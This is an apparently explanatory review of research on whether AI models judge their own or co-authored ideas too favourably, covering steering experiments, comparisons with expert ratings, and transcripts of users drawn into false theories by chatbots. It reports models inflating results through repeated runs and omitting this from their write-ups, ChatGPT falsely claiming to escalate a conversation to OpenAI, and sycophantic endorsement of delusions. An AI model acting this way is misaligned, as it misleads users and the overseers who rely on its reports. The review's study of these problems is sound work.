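Researchers can also directly control whether a model claims to have written a text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found a pattern of activations related to the idea of "self". Adding it made this small model claim it had written texts by people, and subtracting it made the model deny writing its own, both with close to 100% success. Perplexity barely predicted the model's claims without this steering, with correlations of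 0.16 at most.

If the manager asks the chatbot, "Did you write this?", they will therefore learn little about whether the model's familiarity with the text affected its score. This may also partly explain why labels such as "you wrote this" had so little effect on ratings of code.

### Do judges simply prefer familiar text?

A model could favour its own writing without recognising it, just because it prefers text that it finds predictable. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) propose this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of chatbot replies for which people had already voted for the better one. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other. In one example, where a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own reply, which began by explaining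 that a language model can't see physical objects, to a plain list from GPT-3.5.

Wataoka and colleagues compared the perplexity of the two replies in each pair. Most of the models they could test favoured the reply with lower perplexity, and did so more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, most were about as likely to choose another model's reply as their own. The researchers concluded that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text, since a model's own text is usually the most familiar to it.

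The evidence is only correlational, and the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias. Later studies suggest that familiarity is part of the explanation but not all of it:

- In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which paired answers in different languages, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity would then account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.
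- Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference when judges scored unlabelled sets of story ingredients, once they had allowed for quality and for how strict each judge was. Each model had a recognisable pattern of choices, so its own sets should have been familiar to it. But the researchers didn't measure perplexity, and a familiar choice of ingredients may not work like familiar prose.
- Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that an answer had failed, and compared how often judges wrongly passed their own answers and those of unrelated models. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, judges of computer code were 1.48 times as likely to pass their own. On medical advice and instruction-following the ratios were 1.03 and 0.94, but these judges had shown little self-preference there to begin with.

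The coding result is the most direct evidence against familiarity being the only explanation, because the answers compared were all fairly predictable to the judge. But the judge's own answers may still have been the most predictable of these.

Pombal and colleagues also divided the judges' own coding answers by whether the judge recognised them as its own. The ratio was 1.88 for those it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. Recognition may explain this large gap, but a judge's opinion of an answer could also affect whether it claims the answer as its own. Wang and colleagues found that some models were more likely to claim a piece of software work as their own if it had succeeded. A judge that mistakenly thinks an answer is good may therefore both pass it and claim it.

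Familiarity also can't easily explain self-attribution bias, since a model's own code should also be familiar when it appears in a user's message. Familiarity may matter more for ideas. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* describes an experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. If the chatbot rewrote the manager's rough observations in its own smooth prose, part of the 8 may reflect that prose.

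### A signal for whose turn it is

Tsui looked for the internal difference behind the self-correction blind spot, in which a model corrects an error in a user's message but not in its own. The method was to record the activations at the last word of a planted error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's turn. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over many problems gives what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction:

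direction = average of (activations in the model's turn − activations in the user's turn)

Tsui then left the error in the model's turn but subtracted this direction from the activations, which moved them towards the state they have when the model reads a user's message. The models corrected more errors as the steering strength rose from 1 to 3. A random change of the same size generally had little effect, and steering the opposite way generally didn't help. A direction calculated from school mathematics also worked on trivial questions and harder mathematics.

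Raising the steering strength to 5 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the trivial questions from 48.6% to 27.3%. The model also sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before making a correction, as if its own words were a user's message. Tsui steered only two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Tsui planted the errors and changed only which turn they appeared in, so the experiment is evidence about role, not authorship. Studying authorship requires keeping the turn the same and changing the writer. G. and Lindsey did this in one test, where Llama read conversations whose assistant turns contained either its own replies or those of a small Qwen model. The internal patterns that tracked surprise and entropy were almost unrelated in the two cases. Models therefore seem to register both whose turn it is and whether the text is their own.

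The role signal also doesn't fully explain the blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after an error prompted many corrections but moved the activations by only 0.09 and 0.01, compared with steering strengths of 1 to 3 on the same scale. At least one other mechanism must therefore produce the same behaviour.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the blind spot, but the theory has serious flaws. It treats an error as a disturbance that is multiplied by a factor, ρ, as the model writes. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance dies away. If ρ is 1 or more, the disturbance persists and the model can't correct the error. In this theory, a word such as "Wait" prompts a correction only if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ). The paper reports a ρ of 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which gives a threshold of −0.13,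 so any word should cure that model's blind spot. The proof also derives an upper limit on the word's strength and then presents it as a lower limit. Finally, the theory makes a wrong assumption about how a model's internal state passes from word to word.

### Does any of this make the verdict more lenient?

The steps up to low entropy have reasonable support. A model's own text is predictable to it, which makes it more confident about the next word. The argument lacks a step from that confidence to a favourable judgement. Entropy measures how sure the model is of its next word, whatever that word is. It can be just as low when the model is 97% sure that the next word is "3" as when it is 97% sure of "8".

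A model that continues its own text very confidently may still be less likely to write "however" and raise an objection. This is speculation, and neither G. and Lindsey nor Wataoka and colleagues tested it.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, in which the researchers steered models' activations while the models chose between their own answers and those of others. Steering reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, but its effects were unstable when the model was right to prefer its own answer. Changing activations can therefore change a verdict. However, the researchers built their steering patterns from examples of self-preference, not from the signals for surprise, role or authorship.

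| Signal | What steering changed | Effect on ratings of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise (G. and Lindsey) | Confidence about the next word | Not tested |
| Idea of "self" (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Claims of authorship | Not tested |
| Conversational role (Tsui) | Correction of planted errors | Not tested |
| Self-preference (Barzdukas and colleagues) | Choices between pairs of answers | Not tested |

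A direct test would need an open model that researchers could steer and a set of plans whose outcomes they already knew. The model would develop each plan with a user, then rate it in the same conversation while the researchers raised its surprise signal as it reread its own turns. The controls would be a random change of the same size and ratings of plans that the model had no part in.

If low surprise causes leniency, raising the surprise signal should lower the ratings of the model's own bad plans more than those of its good ones, and AUROC should rise. If entropy changes but the ratings don't, low entropy is probably a side effect of reading familiar text. If the ratings of all plans fall equally, regardless of who wrote them, the steering has only made the model harsher. Repeating the test with the "self" and role signals could show whether authorship or place in the conversation matters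 more.

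## How well models judge research ideas against outside standards

Showing that a favourable verdict is wrong requires a standard from outside the conversation. Researchers have used ratings by human experts, the results of experiments, and automated checks such as proof verification. Experts or a year's records could test the trust ledger, but an automated check could not.

### Experts and models rate ideas differently

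Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, made the largest comparison with experts. They had 26 language models generate hypotheses from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses. The 6,749 scientists who responded returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Three AI judges then rated the hypotheses on the same scale. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' was no higher than 0.35 on any measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

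The AI ratings also clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to give extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale. If a judge gives nearly every idea a 6 or a 7, its scores do little to distinguish better ideas from worse ones.

These judges are no longer current, but somewhat newer models rate novelty in a similar way. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on ideas that experts had already scored, and found a strong bias towards middle scores. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models particularly avoided judging ideas "not novel" and looked for some novelty even when there was none. The models had not helped develop these ideas, so the trust ledger's score of 8 could partly reflect a general tendency to give few low scores.

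Experts are an imperfect standard too. The scientists in the study by Bao and colleagues preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, so people also favour familiar ideas. Among the 26,731 conference submissions the researchers examined, reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. A model that often disagrees with one expert may therefore do no worse than a second expert.

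Training can improve language models' weak agreement with experts. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it then agreed with a scientist about which of two hypotheses was more novel in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science.

### Proposals that students wrote with an AI

Most of these studies use ideas that came entirely from a person or entirely from a model. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, studied ideas that people had developed with an AI. Thirty-five student teams, some working with an AI and the others with only human members, wrote one-page research proposals on questions such as how to predict a paper's citations. Each team submitted a first version and a revision a week later, which gave 36 proposals from teams with an AI and 34 from teams without. Human reviewers and four AI judges scored every proposal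 from 1 to 5 on five qualities and overall, and ranked the proposals on the same question.

The human reviewers gave the AI-assisted proposals almost the same overall scores as the others. The estimated difference was 0.04 points in favour of AI assistance (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40), so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Only one of the 20 questions had proposals from both kinds of team, so differences between the questions could also have hidden or created an effect. Revision helped both kinds of team, raising overall scores by 0.18 points on average.

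GPT-4.1, the AI judge that agreed best with the reviewers overall, was more favourable to the AI-assisted proposals.

| Measure | Judge | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overall score | Human reviewers | 3.45 | 3.41 | +0.04 |
| Average overall score | GPT-4.1 | 3.94 | 3.76 | +0.18 |
| Overall score of 4 or more | Human reviewers | 27.8% | 20.6% | +7.2 points |
| Overall score of 4 or more | GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 76.5% | +18.0 points |

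GPT-4.1's preference was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that it was more biased than the humans. The gap between GPT-4.1's difference of 0.18 and the humans' 0.04 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Averaging all six ratings lowered the p-value to 0.059, which is still borderline. These tests also treated each team's two versions as independent, and the researchers reported the comparison for only one of their four AI judges.

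GPT-4.1 and the human reviewers disagreed most about how broadly a proposal would apply. GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others on this quality, while the human reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower. If the pattern is real, an AI judge may reward sweeping claims that a person would question. For example, a chatbot that turned the food bank manager's observation about her own volunteers into a general theory of volunteering might have raised the idea's score without making the idea more accurate.

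The teams wrote these proposals with AI, but GPT-4.1 read each finished page in a new prompt. Unlike the manager's chatbot, it had no hopeful user and didn't see the conversation that produced the proposal or any earlier praise. The study also doesn't name the AI that the teams used, so GPT-4.1 may have been judging another model's contributions. The result is evidence about how an AI judge treats AI-assisted work, and only indirectly about how a model treats an idea it has just helped develop.

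The study also illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination. The scores from Qwen 2.5 72B differed from the reviewers' average by 0.58 points, almost the same as a typical individual reviewer's 0.57. Yet its rankings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the reviewers' rankings, compared with 0.61 for an individual reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored proposals 0.83 points too low on average, but its scores followed the reviewers' order most closely of the four AI judges. Its scores would therefore have been more useful than Qwen's for choosing between several ideas.

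### AI involvement can raise or lower a score

Studies of scientific papers disagree about whether AI judges favour AI-assisted work. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared human reviews of conference papers with reviews that a model wrote without human help. The AI reviews were more lenient overall, but not especially lenient towards AI-assisted papers. The gap between AI and human reviews was largest for the weakest papers, and the model would have accepted some that human reviewers rejected. As with GPT-5's ratings of its own broken code, the extra points went mainly to poor work, but here the judge had not helped write it.

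*LLM-REVal* (2025), by contrast, found that AI reviewers preferred papers by AI authors. In the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, human checkers chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Checking such extreme pairs helps to reveal a bias but can't show how large it usually is.

Labels showing who wrote a text can reverse a model's preference. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one small incident in 99 styles. They asked 13 models to compare passages from the book's English translation with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. Human participants shifted in the same direction but less, from 47.8% with correct labels to 61.5% with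 swapped ones.

The labels affected the models' judgments even on a rule that anyone could check. One exercise forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The models chose this attempt in 28.9% of trials when it had an AI label and in 63.9% when it had a human label. Some models praised the attempt for leaving out the letter.

This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' finding that models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. But Chae and colleagues labelled work as either the judge's own or another language model's, while Haverals and Martin labelled it as written by either an AI or a human. A model could favour its own work over another model's and still mark down AI writing in general.

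Judging literary style is very different from judging a theory of volunteering, and a forced choice between two texts can turn a slight preference into a large percentage. Still, if the food bank manager pastes her summary into a new chat and adds that she wrote it with an AI, the model could give it a lower score for reasons unrelated to its content.

### What happens when someone tries the idea

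Experts can also misjudge whether an idea will work. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper on the results. Expert reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores with the scores experts had given the ideas before they were carried out, both out of 10.

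| Measure | Source of idea | Before the experiment | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Human | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Effectiveness | AI | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | Human | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| Overall | AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas began with higher scores than the human ideas, but their scores fell far more, a statistically significant difference. They ended below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final gap wasn't statistically significant.

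Agreement with human experts is not enough to show that an AI judge is right, because the experts made the early mistake, and experts and AI judges alike may overrate an idea that reads well. The food bank manager could learn more from a trial than from further opinions. She could give half of her under-used volunteers extra responsibility and compare how many in each half stay. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and current ones may produce ideas that hold up better.

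### Can models predict the result?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas had performed better, using 1,585 pairs of ideas from published AI papers. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time when it could consult earlier papers. Further training on 6,000 older pairs raised its accuracy to 77%.

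The researchers describe the 51.9% as no better than guessing, which may be a little harsh. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. Random guessing would have been right both times for only 25% of pairs.

Human experts also found the task hard. In a small sample of 45 difficult pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right on 22, and the trained system was right on 29.

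*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found a similar benefit from training on outcomes. GPT-5 chose the better of two ideas 61.1% of the time, while a much smaller model trained on past results reached 77.1%. A chatbot's general ability therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well it can tell which ideas will work.

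Current models do better when they can see exactly what someone plans to do. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 proposed changes to small machine learning programs, ran them, and asked five models to predict each new score. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, compared with 69% for Kimi K3, the worst of the five.

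Three of the models had also proposed the ideas, so the researchers tested for self-preference by comparing how optimistic each model was about its own ideas with how optimistic the other models were about them. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is good evidence that current models don't automatically favour their own proposals when a new prompt asks for a concrete prediction.

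But the average could hide a different bias. In half the cases, the researchers had asked for ideas that would improve the program, and in the other half, for plausible ideas that would make it worse. A model that agreed with its own earlier expectations would be too optimistic about the first half and too pessimistic about the second, and the two errors could cancel out. There was also no user, and the model making the prediction couldn't see any earlier conversation.

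*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that adding records of past experiments raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27, and could improve the rankings more than switching models or increasing the reasoning effort. The experiments were all about AI systems. For the manager, the equivalent records would be her own figures on who left, when, and what they had been doing.

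When an idea has no single result to predict, a researcher may have to judge it by what others did later. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had an older Llama model generate 200 ideas for AI research and looked for similar papers from the following 30 months. Ideas scored higher if the matching papers were cited more or accepted at leading conferences. Among the 100 ideas from a system that could search the literature, those that an AI judge considered more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). The overrated ideas were typically grand and vague, such as proposals for "holistic frameworks". One broad framework received 8 out of 10 but matched no later paper.

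The trust ledger is also a framework and has the same score, but this isn't strong evidence against it. Jiang's measure penalises originality, because an unusual idea is less likely to resemble what other people publish. The Llama model's training data also extended six months into the period its ideas were supposed to anticipate, so some of its successes may not have been predictions.

### Misleading reports of a model's own results

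A model can also give a misleading account of a result it has already seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

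Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show they recognised the problem. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their new methods in detail, though the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on.

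Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The misleading impression came mostly from omissions, which a reader can't detect from the write-up alone. The models' reasoning was sometimes franker than their conclusions, so the reports don't show that the models sincerely overrated their work. Similarly, in the simulated arguments over false beliefs, a model that gave in often still had the correct fact in its reasoning.

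The manager's chatbot had no experiment to misreport, but its summary at turn 30 could have the same fault. If it leaves out the students who go every May, anyone who reads only the summary will judge a theory that seems to have no exceptions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. The checker rejects a proof with a gap, however confident it sounds and whether a person, a model or both wrote it. In 2026, mathematicians working with AI systems produced important proofs that passed this test. Some co-authored ideas, including very ambitious ones, are therefore correct, and a reviewer who dismisses them all is also badly calibrated.

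A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't establish that the formal statement means what its author intended or that the assumptions hold in the real world. The food bank manager's chatbot could turn the trust ledger into equations and correctly prove that volunteers leave once effort exceeds responsibility by a certain amount, even if no real volunteer behaves that way.

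### Why most approved ideas can still be wrong

Even a fairly good judge will approve mostly bad ideas if good ones are rare. Suppose that 2% of ambitious frameworks are sound, and that a judge passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. (Nobody knows the real figures.) Out of 1,000 frameworks, 20 are sound and the judge passes 18 of them. It also passes 294 of the 980 unsound ones. Only 18 of the 312 approved frameworks are sound, or about 6%:

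P(sound, given a pass) = (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30) ≈ 0.06

This judge has an AUROC of 0.80, so it isn't a poor one. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Frameworks that are sound | Sound ones passed | Unsound ones passed | Approved frameworks that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 30% | 6% |
| 2% | 90% | 60% | 3% |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |

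If a long, friendly conversation made the judge pass twice as many unsound frameworks, the proportion of approved frameworks that are sound would fall from 6% to 3%. A much stricter judge would raise that proportion only to 27%.

The judge in the example is right 70% of the time, and it cuts 1,000 candidates to 312 while keeping 18 of the 20 sound frameworks. It is more useful than a reviewer who rejects everything, who would be right 98% of the time but never find a sound framework. About 6% of the frameworks the judge approves are sound, compared with 2% of all candidates, so its approval may justify a quick test but not much confidence.

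The base rate also depends on what the idea claims. A new general theory of why people volunteer is unlikely to be true, while the claim that under-used volunteers at one food bank leave sooner is quite likely to be true. If a model judged both equally favourably, the manager would have good reason to believe the claim about the food bank but little reason to believe the general theory.

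## Transcripts of people who built theories with a chatbot

Published transcripts of people who built theories with a chatbot come closest to the food bank manager's situation. They combine a shared framework, earlier praise, a hopeful user and a very long history, which the experiments study separately. They are also the least controlled evidence, and most come from people who became convinced of something false and suffered for it.

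The manager's case is far more typical, since very few people who develop an idea with a chatbot lose touch with reality. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, though Nicholls and colleagues warn that the figure rests on broad definitions. The transcripts are still relevant to ordinary ideas, because they record how chatbots answered when people asked whether their theories were real.

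### Allan Brooks and his formula

Allan Brooks is a small-business owner in Toronto with no history of mental illness. He began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation took 300 hours and that Brooks also came to believe the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He stopped believing these things after about three weeks, and the New York Times told his story in August 2025.

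Brooks did what people usually advise and asked the chatbot to be honest. He repeatedly asked for confirmation, at one point checking that ChatGPT wasn't just hyping him up. According to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, several of them psychiatrists, ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real.

Fifty reassurances sound like strong evidence, but they would be strong only if each were a fresh judgement. In the earlier example of a fairly good judge, one approval raised the chance that an ambitious framework was sound from 2% to 6%. Five independent approvals from judges of the same quality would raise it to 83%:

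P(sound, given five passes) = (0.02 × 0.90⁵) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90⁵ + 0.98 × 0.30⁵) ≈ 0.83

If the judge only repeats its first verdict, the chance stays at 6% however often the user asks. Replies within one conversation are probably much closer to this second case, because the model's input for each new verdict includes its earlier ones. A user who keeps asking can therefore become steadily more confident even though the extra replies add almost no information.

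Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the whole transcript and ran it through classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that OpenAI had developed and released. Futurism reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness". Brooks's theory was baseless, so a useful reviewer would have disagreed far more often.

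ChatGPT eventually changed its position. After Brooks realised that it was feeding his delusions, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review and had submitted several critical flags. The claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT could now escalate conversations itself, and OpenAI confirmed that it could not.

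So ChatGPT's confession was also unreliable, although Brooks was right to abandon the theory. The chatbot had switched from supporting his belief to supporting his doubt, and it made up facts as it did so.

Google's Gemini helped Brooks stop believing his theory. This may be because Gemini hadn't taken part in the original conversation, but it was also a different model from ChatGPT, and Brooks may have described the theory differently once he had doubts. To separate these explanations, someone would have to start a new conversation with ChatGPT using the description Brooks gave Gemini, and give Gemini the full transcript of the original conversation.

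The case also became famous because it went badly. If a thousand other people asked about their formulas and were correctly told they were wrong, their transcripts would not have made the news. One case can prove that a chatbot can reassure someone fifty times about a false theory, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Nine of the logs included new pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. The researchers listed 28 features and used a Gemini model to look for them in every message.

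The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the topic in 37.5% of their messages, and summarised what the user had said in 36.3%. The researchers noticed that chatbots often combined the two by rephrasing the user's thought, extending it, and then calling it unique and important. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

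The food bank conversation contains a much milder version of this pattern. The model called the manager's observation a real insight, turned it into a theory and gave the theory a name. Each step could be useful by itself, but together they can make a small observation look like a large discovery without adding any evidence.

The 37.5% figure comes from an unusual group. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, partly through a support group, and left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of ordinary users. If chatbots make grand claims in 2% of ordinary brainstorming messages, 37.5% is strikingly high, but if the ordinary rate is 30%, grand claims are mostly normal chatbot behavior and wouldn't explain why these 19 people came to harm.

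On a sample of 560 messages, the Gemini model's automatic labels agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The human raters often disagreed with one another too, since it isn't always obvious when praise becomes a claim of grand significance. About four in five of the conversations used GPT-4o, an old model.

Conversations also tended to go on longer after messages that ascribed grand significance. Grand praise may keep people talking, or people who are already excited may both talk longer and attract more praise. It's impossible to tell from the logs which explanation is right, because nobody deliberately varied the praise.

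### Giving the same conversation to other models

Researchers can test what another model would have done in the same position by giving it the transcript and asking it to continue. Nicholls and colleagues did this with their role-played conversation about a simulated world, in which GPT-5.0 Instant had encouraged the user's delusion. A longer conversation history made some models less safe and others safer.

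The raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on risky behaviour, such as accepting or extending the delusion, and on protective behaviour, such as questioning it. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Claude Opus 4.5's average protective score rose from 1.96 with no history to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 after 116. Grok 4.1 Fast's risk score was already 1.65 with no history.

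Reality testing, a part of the protective score that is especially relevant to judging ideas, measures how far a reply challenges the user's beliefs or offers another explanation. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.75 on this with no history but 0.25 after 50 turns. It still objected to some harmful actions, but it argued from within the theory without questioning its premise. Similarly, a chatbot that debates whether the trust ledger needs four stages or five has already accepted that volunteers keep a ledger.

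Flattery was a poor warning sign of a risky reply. The raters scored it separately and found little of it in any of the models, and some of the most damaging replies contained none. A calm, technical answer that takes the theory for granted may mislead a user more than an enthusiastic one, because the user has less reason to be suspicious.

In a test resembling self-review, the researchers told each model about the experiment after the full 116 turns and asked it to evaluate the conversation. GPT-4o defended the assistant's conduct. Gemini 3 Pro said that it had "reinforced, and systematized the delusions". Gemini could therefore identify the problem, but it had not done so during the conversation.

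Each model gave only one reply, and the researchers did not score the replies. Telling a model about documented harms also hints that it should be critical, much as "be brutally honest" does. Still, the result suggests that a model can give a poor verdict inside a conversation even when it has the knowledge to give a better one.

Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped without such a hint. It told the user that it had got caught up in the framework they were building, withdrew its support and suggested that he seek help. GPT-5.0 Instant had written the earlier replies that Claude was apologising for. Earlier endorsements in the assistant's turns therefore don't make every model keep endorsing an idea.

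The experiment can't isolate the effect of length, because the later turns were also more extreme. By turn 116, the user thought he could edit reality, which is a much clearer reason for concern than anything in the first 50 turns.

### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of a role-played one. They took 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions. They gave the tested model the original conversation up to and including each user message and had it write a reply. GPT-5.1 checked the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original conversation.

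The table shows how often the replies contained delusional content. This category includes endorsing implausible beliefs, but also false claims about the chatbot's abilities, claims that it is conscious, and talk of awakening or emergence.

| Source of the replies | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
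| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |

Every model did better than the original chatbots, but this comparison is misleading because the researchers had chosen the excerpts for their harmful behaviour. A second attempt was likely to look better even if the model hadn't changed. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, and its rate fell from 86.2% in the originals to 50.3% in the replay. The replay also left out features of the original chats, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which may explain part of this fall.

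The replayed GPT-4o is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4's 15.6% is still a large improvement on it, but both Gemini 2.5 models and Grok 4.20 did worse. GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, an older model from the same company. GPT-5.4's rate was only 2.6 percentage points lower when it was allowed to reason more, and that difference could be due to chance. All these models now have successors, so the table is better evidence of how much models can vary than of how today's chatbots behave.

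Gemini helped Brooks see that his theory was false, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in nearly two thirds of its replies when it took over other people's conversations. The comparison is loose because "delusional content" covers much more than endorsing a theory. But it suggests that Gemini's advantage with Brooks may have come partly from assessing the theory outside the original conversation.

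The researchers also tested longer histories by adding up to several hundred earlier messages. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after they controlled for how often the earlier assistant messages had shown the same behaviour. The added messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, the category that includes grand claims about a user's ideas. This result is the closest to the trust ledger, and it gives no reason to think that a model's praise would be more extravagant after thirty turns than after ten.

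### Did the models need to have written the theory?

In both replay studies, some models went along with theories they had played no part in building. Reading a conversation in which an assistant has already accepted a theory can therefore be enough for a model to accept it too.

Authorship could still make the problem worse, as it did in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues. When a study replays a conversation, almost every model that continues it is reading replies that a different model wrote. These studies may therefore miss the part of the bias that comes from a model reading its own words.

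GPT-4o is a partial exception, because it had written most of the conversations in *DelusionEval*. It produced delusional content at about the same rate as GPT-4.1, which had written few or none. This is only weak evidence that authorship added little, because the models differ in other ways and may not have been equally prone to producing such content otherwise.

Replays can also make a model look worse than it would be in practice. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that text from another model may put the tested model in a situation it would never reach by itself. For example, a cautious model might have questioned the theory at the third message, and the conversation might never have reached the point where the test begins. The researchers also discard each reply, so neither a good objection nor a bad encouragement affects the rest of the conversation.

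Swapping conversations between two models could separate the effect of context from that of authorship. Two models would each develop the same starting idea over thirty turns with the same simulated user. Each model would then rate both finished ideas, once at the end of its own conversation and once at the end of the other model's. If both models were too generous at the end of either conversation, the cause would be the context. If each was too generous only at the end of its own, authorship would matter as well. The researchers would need outside ratings of both ideas to tell whether the models' ratings were too generous.

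### How true statements can mislead a rational person

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational user can become certain of something false. A chatbot can cause this without lying, by choosing which facts to mention. The users in these cases may therefore not have been gullible, even if accounts of the cases make them seem so.

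In the model, a user starts undecided between a true hypothesis and a false one. In each round, she states one of them, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece supports the true hypothesis 60% of the time and the false one 40%. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot picked a piece at random.

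Now suppose that the chatbot always tells the truth but prefers evidence that agrees with her. If she states the false hypothesis, it can support her whenever at least one of the two pieces points that way:

P(at least one piece supports the falsehood) = 1 − 0.6² = 0.64

She therefore sees support for the falsehood 64% of the time instead of 40%. Since she believes the evidence is a random sample, each supporting piece multiplies her odds in favour of the falsehood by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each opposing piece divides them by 1.5. If she started from even odds, she would be more than 99% sure of the falsehood after seeing twelve more supporting pieces than opposing ones.

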